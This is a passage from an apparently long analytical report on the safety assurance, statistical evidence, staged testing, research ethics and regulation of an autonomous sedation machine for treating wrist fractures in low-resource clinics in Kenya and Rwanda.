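
This is why the project set out to make the whole clinical system safe, not just the pump. According to the University of York, the team used three methods to look for hazards. The Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach involves going through a task step by step to predict the mistakes people could make. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method maps how ordinary variations in different activities, such as a late blood test and a busy nurse, can combine to cause harm. The third was NHS Digital's SMART approach. The university recommends that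 developers analyse hazards across the whole clinical pathway.

For the broken wrist, the pathway runs from the patient's arrival until the cast comes off. It includes hazards that a bench test of the pump would not reveal. Even if the pump works perfectly, the clinic may run out of oxygen before the week ends because it has started sedating patients it used to refer. The officer, reassured by the pump, may leave the room to see someone else. The patient may go home with a tight cast and no way to return if compartment syndrome develops.

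The study is limited because nobody in it had used the autonomous pump, its four patients all came from one hospital, and the interviews took place in 2019. Nurses in that unit often spent a whole shift with one patient, but an override and a clear alert are much less useful in a clinic where the only officer is caring for several people.

The university has since studied other industries. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) argues that assurance often focuses too narrowly on technical measures such as overall performance. It gives the example of an autonomous ship, which has to work with ports and docks as well as steer itself.

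### Assuring software that learns

York researchers have also developed a method for assuring the learned parts of a machine. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) combines standard patterns for a safety case with a process for producing the evidence. AMLAS has six stages and produces 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to software that detects pedestrians so that a car can brake.

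Suppose a developer wants to train software to recognise from a capnograph that a patient has stopped breathing. The six stages would go roughly like this:

1. Define what the software does within the whole machine, and where clinics will use it.
2. Turn the safety need into requirements that someone can test, such as detecting 99% of stops in breathing within 20 seconds, even while the officer is pulling on the wrist.
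3. Collect suitable data. Recordings from patients with breathing tubes would not be enough, because the clinic's patients breathe through the nose and mouth, and the sampling tube can slip.
4. Train the software, and record the choices made along the way.
5. Test it on recordings that the developers have not used.
6. Install it in the real machine, and check that the machine stays safe when the software is wrong.

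Hazard analysis and the safety case work best when the developer can say exactly what the software should do. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Habli, Jia and colleagues, 2022) points out that many learned systems have no clear specification to check them against, and that their inner workings are hard to inspect. "Detect a stop in breathing within 20 seconds" is a clear requirement, but "Choose the right treatment for this patient" is not, because good doctors disagree about which treatment is right.

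One solution is to specify what the software must never do. The University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* describes how researchers used experts' knowledge to define safety rules for software that advises on sepsis treatment. A sedation machine could have similar rules, such as never giving a second dose until the first has had time to act. Ordinary software could enforce these rules whatever the trained model recommended. They would limit the damage from a bad recommendation but would not stop the model from making one.

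Software that keeps learning after installation is harder to assure, because it may no longer behave as it did when it was tested. Sujan and colleagues discuss locking the software and releasing a new version only after testing. This would suit a clinic with a poor internet connection, although any mistake in the locked version would remain until the update arrived.

Even perfect breathing-detection software would address only a small part of the machine's safety. *The Safety of Autonomy*, by McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, argues that established safety methods still apply to autonomous systems but need additions where learned software perceives and decides. The developer of a fracture-care machine would therefore have to analyse the hazards of needles, cylinders and batteries with the established methods, and use the additional ones for the learned software.

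### A safety case for the broken wrist

A safety case has a top claim, smaller claims that together support it, evidence for each, and the operating limits within which the argument applies. Engineers often draw it as a tree, using a set of symbols called Goal Structuring Notation.

The top claim for sedating the patient with the broken wrist could be that no patient goes without effective breathing for longer than 60 seconds. Effective breathing means enough air reaches the lungs, whether the patient breathes or someone ventilates them. By the earlier estimate, a healthy 60 kg adult who receives oxygen through the nose has 143 seconds before blood oxygen falls to 90%, so a 60-second limit leaves a reasonable margin. A 15 kg child has about 65 seconds, so the same limit would leave almost no margin.

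The operating limits could be:

- healthy adults with a closed wrist fracture and a warm hand with normal feeling
- one dose of ketamine, with oxygen flowing before the injection
- a working capnograph, suction device, and bag and mask
- one patient at a time
- a trained rescuer at the patient's head until the patient is alert, with no other task

The top claim depends on all of these sub-claims:

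| Sub-claim | Evidence | Without a trained rescuer |
|---|---|---|
| Staff sedate only patients within the operating limits | A trial of staff using the checklist, with independent review of their decisions | Can still hold |
| The machine gives the intended dose | Bench tests, and trials with wrong vials and wrong weights | Can still hold |
| The oxygen, mask, monitor and batteries work | Records of daily checks, and unannounced visits | Can still hold |
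| An alarm sounds within 20 seconds of a stop in breathing | Tests on recordings from similar clinics | Can still hold |
| Someone starts to respond within another 10 seconds | Timed drills without warning | Doubtful |
| That person gets air into the lungs within another 30 seconds | Timed tests on manikins, and supervised practice on patients in an operating theatre | Fails |
| Someone watches the patient until they are alert | Time-stamped records | Doubtful |

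Without a trained rescuer, the sixth sub-claim has no supporting evidence, so the top claim fails however strong the evidence for the other sub-claims. Even if new software detected a stop in breathing within five seconds, the patient would still be waiting for someone who could ventilate them. Guidance from a distant doctor would not be enough either, because the estimated time to guide an untrained person to the first breath was 100 seconds.

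Laryngospasm could make the top claim false even with a trained rescuer present. The safety case should record this exception, estimate how often it happens, and restate the claim as a maximum failure rate.

A developer might argue instead that the clinic can do without a rescuer because ketamine so rarely stops a patient's breathing. This different safety case would have a top claim about how often breathing stops, and supporting it would need data from a very large number of patients. The clinic could also avoid sedation by using a haematoma block. The safety case would then have to cover the risks of the block, including the rare severe reaction to the local anaesthetic, but it would no longer depend on rescuing every patient whose breathing stops under sedation.

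The manufacturer could not supply all the evidence, because only the clinic can show, for example, that its oxygen cylinder was full on a given morning. Harrison, Despotou and Arvanitis write in *Hazards for the Implementation and Use of Artificial Intelligence* that in Britain the manufacturer of a digital health system and the organisation that operates it share the duty of safety assurance. A clinic with one officer could hardly write a safety case, so a district hospital or health ministry would probably have to write it and visit the clinic often enough to check that it was still accurate.

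### When a safety case is only paperwork

The main criticism of safety cases is that their writers already believe the machine is safe and look for evidence to support that belief. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has warned that asking engineers to argue that a system is safe encourages this confirmation bias. She would rather have them look for ways it could be unsafe.

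The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the accident. The people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise.

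The developer of a sedation machine could easily make the same mistake by citing the 401 Kenyan caesareans in which nobody needed a bag and mask as evidence that clinics don't need a rescuer, although the series was too small to show that.

Several steps can reduce the problem. The developer can state in advance which result would defeat each claim, as the FDA did with missed alarms in the SEDASYS study. Reviewers from outside the company can try to find flaws in the argument, and they should include anaesthetists, clinical officers and patients. The safety case should list the evidence against each claim beside the evidence for it, and be short enough for the clinical officer to read. Haddon-Cave suggested calling these documents "risk cases" to remind people of their purpose.

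The safety case also has to change when there is new evidence or the clinic itself changes. If a drill shows that the officer takes 70 seconds to get air into a manikin, the clinic should stop sedating patients until the officer has practised and passed the test. A new oximeter, a different strength of ketamine or the departure of the only trained nurse's aide should also prompt a review, because the existing safety case no longer describes the clinic accurately.

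## How many patients a safety claim needs

A developer who wanted clinics to sedate patients without a trained rescuer would have to show that patients almost never need one. A record without deaths doesn't prove much unless it is very long, because a fairly dangerous method can easily be used on hundreds of patients without a death.

### The rule of three

If each patient has a risk p of dying, the chance that one patient survives is 1 − p. The chance that n patients all survive is (1 − p)ⁿ, as long as one death does not make another more likely. The higher the risk, the less likely a record without deaths becomes. The usual upper limit is the risk at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

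(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) credits the rule to Hanley, a Canadian statistician, and applies it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported an injury to a major blood vessel that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or even 12 in 100.

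In the Kenyan series of 1,216 operations, no patient died from ketamine, according to Sessler. The upper limit is 3/1,216, or about 1 in 400. This does not mean that ketamine kills one patient in 400, only that the series is too small to rule it out. The chance of a record without deaths depends on the true risk:

| True risk of death | No deaths in 401 patients | No deaths in 1,216 | No deaths in 30,000 |
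|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 400 | 37% | 5% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 67% | 30% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 96% | 89% | 5% |

To show that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 patients and no deaths. If each clinic sedated 100 patients a year, this would take 100 clinics three years. That rate may be optimistic. The hospital that accounted for half the Kenyan caesareans did 204 of them with ketamine in nearly eight years, or about 26 a year, though it also used the drug for other operations.

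A safe machine could also fail this test by chance. If its true risk were 1 in 20,000, half the permitted level, the chance of at least one death in 30,000 patients would be 78%. A single death raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the study would then need 47,000 patients.

### Why SEDASYS needed 7,430 patients

The larger of the two SEDASYS studies the FDA required was meant to give 99% confidence that no more than one patient in 1,000 needed rescue by an anaesthesia professional. With no rescues, about 4,603 patients would have been enough, because 0.999⁴⁶⁰³ is 0.01.

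The other 2,827 patients probably allowed for the single rescue that the FDA was willing to tolerate. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, a study of 7,430 patients would expect 7.43 rescues, and the chance of seeing no more than one would be:

exp(−7.43) × (1 + 7.43) = 0.005

The result is 0.5% rather than 1%, which is consistent with the upper end of a two-sided 99% interval. Such an interval leaves 0.5% at each end, just as the 95% interval in a University of York explanation of zero events leaves 2.5% at the upper end.

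This is a reconstruction, because the FDA's summary does not give the formula. beudamed's *P080009 S002* shows that the FDA approved a post-approval study protocol in October 2014, 17 months after it approved the machine. That protocol may have used a different calculation.

Allowing one rescue would have made a good machine more likely to pass. If the true rescue rate were 1 in 10,000, the machine would have about an 83% chance of passing the larger study, which allows one rescue, but only a 63% chance of getting through 4,603 patients without any.

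### Ways to need fewer patients

Near misses are one source of extra evidence because they happen more often than deaths. Suppose one patient dies for every 50 who need ventilation with a bag and mask. A death rate of 1 in 10,000 would then correspond to a ventilation rate of 1 in 200, and treating 600 patients with none needing ventilation would support a claim that the death rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000. This assumes the ratio of deaths to ventilations is the same in the new clinic. If the rescuer there is slow and one in five ventilated patients dies, the same ventilation rate would mean a death rate of 1 in 1,000.

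A developer can sedate 100,000 simulated patients overnight and deliberately include rare faults, which is a good way to find mistakes. But the results can support a claim about the death rate only if problems with the simulated patients and equipment occur as often, and in the same ways, as in real clinics. For example, a simulator that leaves out needles slipping from veins will not produce any deaths from that cause.

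Evidence from earlier patients can also help. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists inject to make X-rays clearer. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one has had one. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%. Winkler and colleagues instead start from a prior, a statement of beliefs held before seeing the new patients. Their prior has an average risk equal to the old agent's and a 95% chance that the risk is at most five times that. The upper limit then falls to 0.11%.

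Most of this improvement comes from assuming that the new agent resembles the old one. The limit varies substantially if the assumed average stays the same but confidence in it changes, though it never exceeds 0.4%. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a similar method for self-driving cars, in which high prior confidence can reduce the required test miles to a feasible number. A developer could use hospital records of ketamine use as a prior for the machine, but anaesthetists gave the drug in those hospitals, and the clinic has no anaesthetists.

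Winkler and colleagues still prefer an honest prior to a deliberately pessimistic limit, because pessimism about one number can cause a mistake about another. Their example is Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them, who was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three as a pessimistic limit on the rate of false alarms made the disorder seem less likely, giving her about a 2% chance of having it, compared with about 5% from an estimate that used everything they knew about the test.

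A randomised comparison can show whether the machine caused a difference, provided the comparison group receives the care the clinic's patients would otherwise get. But it needs even more patients. By the usual formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 2 to 1 per 10,000 would need about 235,000 patients in each group. To detect a fall in desaturation from 8% to 4%, it would need about 550 in each group. The Kenyan AI Consult trial had too few patients to reliably detect differences in deaths or hospital admissions.

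Comparing two upper limits cannot replace a trial. If nobody died among 300 patients sedated by a person and nobody died among 3,000 sedated by a machine, the upper limits on the risk of death are 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The machine looks ten times safer only because it sedated ten times as many patients. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that such comparisons can be incoherent.

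### When less desaturation doesn't mean fewer deaths

Desaturation is only a substitute outcome, like the alignment of a bone on an X-ray, though the sample-size calculation makes it appealing for a trial. According to the FDA, the advisory panel that recommended SEDASYS for approval listed the use of this substitute outcome among its concerns.

It is not enough to know that patients who desaturate are more likely to die. The developer also has to show that reducing desaturation in this particular way reduces deaths. In this invented example, it does the opposite:

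| Per 10,000 patients | Sedation by hand | Sedation by machine |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who desaturate | 1,000 | 200 |
| Share of them who die | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |

The machine prevents 80% of desaturations by giving extra oxygen, but deaths double. The patients who still desaturate have often stopped breathing some time earlier, and staff who were watching only the oximeter find out late.

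Researchers can test whether low blood oxygen during sedation is linked to later harm by recording both in the same patients. Lotte Seibold, Azimaraghi and colleagues (2024), in *Association of ketamine use during procedural sedation*, studied both desaturation and discharge to a nursing home among patients at two American hospital networks. Anaesthetists gave all the sedation, so a clinic using an AI system would need its own study. For fractures, that study should also record lost fingers, nerve damage and whether the patient can work again, none of which an oximeter can detect.

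### When clinics differ

A pooled death rate can hide a dangerous clinic. Suppose the risk of death is 1 in 20,000 at most clinics but 1 in 1,000 at one where nobody can use the bag and mask. If that clinic treats 1% of patients, the pooled risk is about 1 in 17,000, well below the target of 1 in 10,000, but the clinic's patients still face ten times the target risk. At 100 sedations a year, the clinic would have one death every ten years on average, so its staff might believe it was safe.

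The same problem arises if a few clinics supply most of the patients. One of the nine hospitals in the Kenyan caesarean series contributed three of the 401 operations, so the overall result shows almost nothing about that hospital. In the SEDASYS trial, one site accounted for most of the oxygen loss in colonoscopies that used the machine.

Adding more patients at the same clinics does not solve this. If inspectors find a working suction pump at all ten clinics in a trial, up to 26% of clinics elsewhere could still lack one (1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26), whether the ten clinics treated 300 patients or 30,000. With 100 clinics, the figure would fall to 3%.

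Differences between clinics also break the rule of three's assumption that patients are independent. A box of wrongly labelled ketamine could harm several patients in one week, and a faulty oxygen concentrator could endanger everyone at one clinic. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) works out how much confidence a run of successful tests can give when the tests may be related. A developer should therefore report results for each clinic and recruit many clinics, including small and badly equipped ones.

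### After a software update

The 30,000 patients must also have used essentially the same machine. Ethicon finished its main SEDASYS trial in October 2007. beudamed's *P080009 S001* shows that the FDA approved hardware and software changes and a new factory in June 2014. Several more software updates followed, including the 2016 change to how the machine handled disturbances in the oximeter signal, so none of the 1,000 trial patients had used the updated version.

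*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes a way to keep some of the old evidence. Its example is a self-driving car that has driven safely in winter and must now drive in summer. The assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous, and 80% sure that the car's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 in each season. Under these assumptions, 1,000 winter driving situations without a failure can replace only about 120 such situations in summer.

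The benefit of old evidence also levels off. After 200 summer situations without a failure, the assessor can be 84.4% confident that the summer failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Adding 1,000 from winter raises this to 89.9%. Further winter driving adds little, because the assessor still can't rule out that summer is worse.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues count software updates as changes of context, but the software stays the same in their example, so the figure of 120 does not apply to an updated sedation machine. The general point still applies, so results from patients treated with the earlier version are useful evidence only to the extent that there are good reasons to think the new version is no worse. An update that fixes one fault can introduce another.

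Replaying old recordings can help show whether an earlier safety record still applies after a software update. If the earlier version treated 30,000 patients, the developer runs the new version on all of their recorded signals and lists every case in which it would have acted differently. If there are no such cases, the earlier record remains fairly strong evidence. If the new version would have given a second dose of sedative to 600 patients who never received one, the recordings cannot show what would have happened to them next.

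Frequent updates make the problem worse. With 100 clinics and one update a month, each version would treat only about 830 patients, and the upper limit on risk from that version's data alone would be about 1 in 280. A company that wants to claim a risk below 1 in 10,000 should keep the parts that control dosing and alarms unchanged for years at a time, and update the screens or translations separately.

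### A staged release

Nobody should expose 30,000 patients to a new machine just to find out whether it is safe. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, an approach by Bishop and colleagues in which the use of self-driving cars is limited at first and expands as evidence of safe driving accumulates.

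By the rule of three, if 3,000 patients are sedated without a death, the upper limit on the death rate is 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. At that limit, the next 300 patients would be expected to include at most 0.3 deaths. After 30,000 patients without a death, the limit falls to 1 in 10,000, so the same maximum of 0.3 expected deaths would apply to the next 3,000 patients.

A release of the fracture-care machine's sedation system could have five stages. The numbers are illustrative, and assume that 2 patients in 1,000 normally need ventilation:

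| Stage | Sedations | What the machine does | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 100,000 simulated | Treats virtual patients, with faults added on purpose | One dose above the limit, or one missed stop in breathing |
| Silent running | 3,000 | Records what it would have done while a clinician gives the sedative | One proposed dose that independent reviewers consider life-threatening |
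| Advice | 3,000 | Recommends a dose to the clinician | Serious harm after wrong advice, or 12 patients who need ventilation |
| Supervised action | 7,430 | Gives the drug, with an anaesthesia professional on site | One missed alarm, or two rescues by that professional |
| Wider use | 30,000 | Gives the drug, with a trained rescuer at the patient's head | One death from sedation, or 30 patients who need ventilation within a year |

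The limit of 12 in the advice stage is twice the expected number. The trial would reach this limit only 2% of the time if the machine did not change the risk, and about 94% of the time if it tripled the risk. The limits for supervised action come from the two SEDASYS studies.

Silent running puts no patient at risk from the machine's doses, but it tests only the machine's decisions, not their results. It also creates an ethical problem if the software detects a danger that the clinician has missed, as may have happened with one of the Penda patients who died. Researchers should decide beforehand which warnings to pass on to the clinician.

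A committee independent of the company should apply the stopping rules. It should set the limits before the stage begins, because it is easy to find reasons to excuse a case that crosses a limit once it has happened. SEDASYS had a data monitoring committee, which met four times during the main trial and each time recommended that the trial continue.

Even if no patients died in the last stage, that would not justify removing the rescuer. If 2 patients in 1,000 needed ventilation and the rescuer saved them all, the death rate without the rescuer could approach 2 in 1,000, which is 20 times the target.

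### Detecting a doubling of harm

During wider use, 100 clinics would sedate 10,000 patients a year, and about 20 of them would normally need ventilation. If a bad batch of sensors doubled this to 40, a monitoring team with an alert set at 30 cases would have a 96% chance of detecting the change within a year. If nothing had changed, the team would have a 2% chance of getting a false alert that year.

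Counting deaths would work much less well. If one death a year were normal, an alert with a similar rate of false alarms would need four deaths in a year. If the risk doubled, the alert would trigger in only 14% of years. This is a good reason to monitor ventilation too, even though its link to deaths is uncertain.

The team would not want to wait a year for the result, but checking more often creates more chances for a false alarm. If each monthly check had a 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year would be about 22%. Monthly checks would therefore need stricter limits for raising an alarm.

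If staff report only half the cases, a year in which twice as many patients need ventilation looks normal. Forty patients need it, but the monitoring team hears about only 20, so the chance of an alert falls from 96% to 2%.

Reporting can be far less complete than this, even in a closely watched trial. According to the FDA's summary of the SEDASYS trial, monitors recorded desaturation in 35 patients with the machine and 80 without it, but the lists of adverse events include only one case with the machine and 28 without it. Staff may have used a stricter definition for those lists, so the gap doesn't mean that anyone hid cases. But the rate of desaturation was a little over twice as high without the machine by the monitors' count, and about 28 times as high by the lists. Staff knew which patients had the machine, and they may have trusted it to deal with a brief fall in oxygen that they would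 otherwise have written down.

A sedation machine could send its oximeter and capnograph recordings to the monitoring team automatically, and the team could compare them with the clinics' reports. The team could also compare the number of ketamine vials a clinic used with the number of patients it recorded, to find sedations staff gave without the machine. Someone would still have to phone the patients over the following days, because the machine stops recording when the officer takes the sensor off.

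## Whether an imperfect machine is better than no care

Testing the machine on 30,000 patients could take 100 clinics three years. In that time, clinics outside the trial would go on holding some patients down while they set bones, and sending others away. This is the strongest reason to let clinics use the machine sooner, and the argument has five steps:

1. Patients in these clinics now get no care, or poor care.
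2. The machine would make mistakes, but on balance patients would be better off with it.
3. It would not take the place of anything better.
4. Patients would accept it.
5. Health ministries should therefore ask for less proof than rich countries do.

Kong and Liu make a related case for their mobile clinics. They want to pilot "AI doctors" in the least developed countries first, with minimal human supervision, and use the results to help set industry standards. ICTworks, a website about technology in international development, argues that refusing to use AI in poorer countries is also an ethical problem, because people die while others wait for perfect tools. In the same article, it complains that "people are dying" has become an excuse to spread tools that don't yet merit wider use.

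### What patients would get otherwise

The alternative to the machine is seldom no care at all. For the patient with the broken wrist, it could be a haematoma block from a trained clinical officer, ketamine with a rescuer in the room, a splint and a three-hour journey, a bonesetter, or forcible restraint. A clinic can find out which is realistic by checking what happened to its last 100 patients with similar injuries. *How to achieve trustworthy artificial intelligence for health* points out that the same technology might fill a gap in a poor country and replace a service that works well in a rich one. Two clinics in the same district can also differ like this.

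The choice of alternative can change the answer. Suppose 1,000 adults with displaced wrist fractures received each kind of care, with these results (the figures are invented):

| | Lasting disability | Deaths from treatment |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 200 | 0 |
| Machine, with no trained rescuer | 80 | 1 |
| Trained officer with a haematoma block | 100 | 0 |

The machine prevents 120 disabilities for each death it causes when compared with no treatment, but only 20 when compared with a lidocaine block. A ministry might reasonably accept the machine where the alternative is no treatment and reject it where the alternative is the block. If the clinic could offer the block but doesn't, a developer who compares the machine with no treatment credits it with a benefit that a needle and 10 ml of lidocaine could have provided. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* recommends treating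 AI as one of several possible solutions and comparing it with the others.

### Whether the machine would do better

Nobody can know before a trial whether an imperfect machine is better than no care, so anyone who argues for skipping the trial because the machine is better is assuming the result. The record of other medical AI does not justify much confidence. *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence for Public Health Systems in Africa*, a review, found no randomised evaluation in Africa showing that an AI tool improved patients' health. The randomised trial at Penda Health did not clearly show an improvement either.

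Okumu (2026), an orthopaedic surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, discusses the two Penda studies in *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*. He thinks AI could help close the gap in primary care but warns against celebrating before the evidence is complete.

Sedation can kill, and an untreated wrist fracture seldom does, so the machine could be worse than no care for some patients even if it helped most of them.

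### What the clinic would give up

Buying the machine leaves less money for other care. A robot might cost $100,000, which would buy more than 600 of the $150 ketamine kits used in Kenya, though not the training that went with them. The African review recommends that governments weigh AI against proven low-technology care, and Think Global Health warns that tight budgets should not push health systems into buying flashy tools to prove they are innovative.

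Staff are harder to replace than money. If a district's only experienced trainer spends a year teaching officers to use the machine, nobody teaches the haematoma block that year. A government that has bought machines may also see less reason to train anaesthetists, as critics fear will happen with short ketamine courses.

The machine could also improve a clinic's other care. A clinic that gets oxygen, suction and a capnograph to use the machine could also use them for newborns and people with pneumonia. But this is mainly an argument for the equipment, which the ministry could buy without the machine.

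### Agreeing while in pain

A patient with a broken wrist may agree to anything that might stop the pain. They may also depend on the officer who is asking, and have no money for the journey to a hospital.

Consent can still be meaningful when a patient has no good alternative, as when someone with a burst appendix agrees to surgery. It would be insulting to tell poor patients that their circumstances make them unable to decide. It matters more whether the people offering the machine could easily have provided another option. If a sponsor pays for a pump and a satellite link but not for local anaesthetic, it is partly responsible for the patient's lack of choice.

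The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964, last revised October 2024), the main international statement on research ethics, has several rules that would help. Researchers must explain the study in plain language and make sure the patient has understood. If the patient depends on the researcher or may feel under pressure, a qualified person outside that relationship must ask for consent. Refusing must not affect the patient's ordinary care. For a child, a parent or other legal representative must consent, and researchers should respect the child's own refusal.

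The clinic should splint the wrist and relieve the pain before asking for the patient's consent. The explanation should cover what the machine will do by itself, whether an anaesthetist is available, and who will help if breathing stops. Someone could then ask the patient to repeat this in their own words. The clinic also needs an alternative to offer a patient who refuses. A clinic with only one officer would have trouble finding an independent person to seek consent, so a nurse at the district hospital might have to do it by phone.

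### A different comparison is not a lower standard of proof

The last step of the argument confuses the question of what the machine has to outperform with the question of how sure anyone has to be that it does.

Suppose a ministry normally requires 95% confidence that the risk of death from sedation is below 1 in 10,000. A trial would need about 30,000 patients without a death to show this. If the ministry decided that its patients' alternatives were so poor that a risk of 1 in 1,000 was acceptable, about 3,000 patients without a death would be enough for the same 95% confidence.

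If the ministry instead approved the machine after 300 patients without a death, its confidence that the risk was below 1 in 1,000 would be only 26%, because 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ = 0.26. A machine that killed one patient in 300 on average would have a better than one in three chance of passing that test.

Poor local care is a good reason to compare the machine with the care patients would otherwise get. It is a weaker reason to accept less certainty about the machine's safety, because the clinic is less able to save a patient if the machine harms them.

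### The HIV trials of the 1990s

Researchers argued over the same distinction 30 years ago. In 1994 a trial in the United States and France found that the drug zidovudine cut the share of mothers with HIV who passed the virus to their babies from about 25% to 8%. Mothers took it during pregnancy and labour, and their babies took it for six weeks after birth. A full course cost roughly $800, far more than health services in the worst-affected countries could pay.

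Researchers then tested shorter and cheaper courses in Africa, Asia and the Caribbean. Many of these trials gave the comparison group a placebo. Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe of Public Citizen, an American campaign group, condemned the trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1997. They argued that researchers were letting babies become infected when a proven treatment existed, and that the short course should be compared with the full one.

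Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who led the main American agencies for health research and disease control, replied in the same journal. They argued that a comparison with the full course might show that the short course was worse, but not whether it was better than no treatment, which was what women in those countries actually received. Edward Mbidde, who chaired Uganda's AIDS research committee, objected that Ugandans were doing this research on their own people and for their benefit.

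In 1998 a placebo-controlled trial in Thailand found that a short course of zidovudine halved mother-to-child transmission of HIV, from 18.9% to 9.4%. Other researchers then largely stopped using placebos in such trials. Critics could still point to a Harvard team that had planned its own Thai trial without a placebo.

Both sides wanted randomised trials. The defenders of the placebo wanted to compare the short course with local care and get firm proof. They did not propose giving it untested to every woman because she had nothing else. Their argument therefore doesn't support a developer who wants to skip the trial.

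The zidovudine trials give only limited support to a trial that compares the machine with holding patients down. The full course of zidovudine was far too expensive for the countries concerned, but a haematoma block (local anaesthetic injected at the fracture) is cheap, and a clinical officer can learn to do it.

### The current research rules

The dispute influenced later versions of the *Declaration of Helsinki*. According to the World Medical Association's *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki*, the 2000 revision supported placebo trials only where no proven treatment exists. The current text requires researchers to test a new treatment against the best proven one, with two exceptions. They may use a placebo or no treatment if no proven treatment exists. They may also use something less effective than the best proven treatment if there are compelling scientific reasons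 and participants face no added risk of serious or irreversible harm.

A trial that left adults with displaced wrist fractures untreated is unlikely to meet either condition, because proven treatments exist and the harm from a badly healed wrist can be permanent. The comparison group should therefore get a haematoma block from a trained officer, or ketamine for those who cannot have the block.

The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) publishes more detailed guidelines, last revised in 2016. CIOMS acknowledges that researchers in a poor country may want to test a treatment that is worse than the best one but is the only one the country could afford. It describes the choice of comparison in such trials as controversial and leaves it largely to the ethics committee. It also expects sponsors to plan how the local population will get the treatment if it works. That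 plan would matter more here than continued access for the trial's patients, who usually don't need the machine again once their wrist is set.

The *Declaration* also limits where a trial may start. Research in a vulnerable community must respond to that community's needs, and the community must stand to benefit. Researchers should include vulnerable people only if the work cannot be done elsewhere, or if leaving them out would worsen the inequality they face. Early tests of a sedation pump, with an anaesthetist beside the patient, could run in a well-staffed hospital, so they should. Only the later tests need a small clinic. Kong and Liu's hope of setting industry standards would not justify starting in the poorest countries.

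Another rule lets a doctor try an unproven treatment on an individual patient when approved options are inadequate and no trial is open to that patient. A ministry could not use this rule to put the machine into 100 clinics, because the World Medical Association forbids using it to avoid the protections that apply to research.

### The cost of delay

The best reply to these arguments is that caution also harms patients, and incident reports don't count them. Suppose the machine would prevent 20 disabilities per 1,000 patients compared with the block, and clinics could treat 10,000 patients a year. Each year of delay would then leave 200 more people disabled.

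But starting too early can do just as much harm. If the machine killed one patient in 400, the highest rate consistent with the Kenyan ketamine series, a year of use at the same scale would cause 25 deaths. A staged trial reduces both harms, because patients in the participating clinics get the machine while researchers find out whether it is safe.

Another good reply is that some standards were written with rich hospitals in mind. Most primary care facilities in poorer countries lack oxygen, so a rule against sedating without it can mean that patients have their bones set with no pain relief. This is a fair criticism of rules about equipment and qualifications that do little for safety. Standards should be relaxed where the local alternative is worse, but not where the danger is the same everywhere. Sedation still requires a rescuer, because a patient who stops breathing in rural Kenya runs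 out of oxygen at least as fast as one in London.

Delay would also be hard to justify for a patient with a cold, white hand if nobody can restore the circulation without sedation. Even a machine with a fairly uncertain record could then be the better choice, provided someone in the room can use a bag and mask.

### Who could give permission in Kenya and Rwanda

The machine would need several kinds of permission. A regulator has to approve it as a device, and may have to approve a new use of the drug. Someone with the right licence has to prescribe and give the sedative. Any trial also needs approval from an ethics committee, or from two if the sponsor is abroad, since the *Declaration* requires approval in both the host country and the sponsor's.

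In Kenya, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board regulates both drugs and devices. The Star (2026) reported in April that the board had published a guideline on medical software, including software built into machines. Developers would have to show that their software is safe and accurate, and the board is asking them to train AI on Kenyan data. Developers would also have to store patients' data in Kenya and not share it with third parties, which could complicate supervision by a doctor abroad.

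It is unclear whether the guideline is final. *Kenya tightens oversight of medical device software* (Ouma, 2026) called it a draft that same month, and *Kenya Pushes Clinical-Level Oversight for AI Tools in Healthcare* (Ngugi, 2026) reported in May that the board was still drafting rules for AI. According to all three sources, the strictest requirements would apply to the riskiest software, such as tools that diagnose patients or guide treatment.

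The Rwanda FDA's *Guidelines for Review and Approval of Software as Medical Devices (SaMD)* (2025), which took effect in December 2025, sort software into four categories by how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software influences the decision. A program that chose the ketamine dose would probably fall into one of the two highest categories, while one that only informed the officer would fall into one of the two lowest. The lower categories may understate the risk of advice, since studies of automation bias show that clinicians often follow wrong suggestions.

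| | Kenya | Rwanda |
|---|---|---|
| Software built into a machine | Covered | Not covered, because these guidelines apply only to standalone software |
| Data for learned software | Should include Kenyan patients | Must represent the intended patients |
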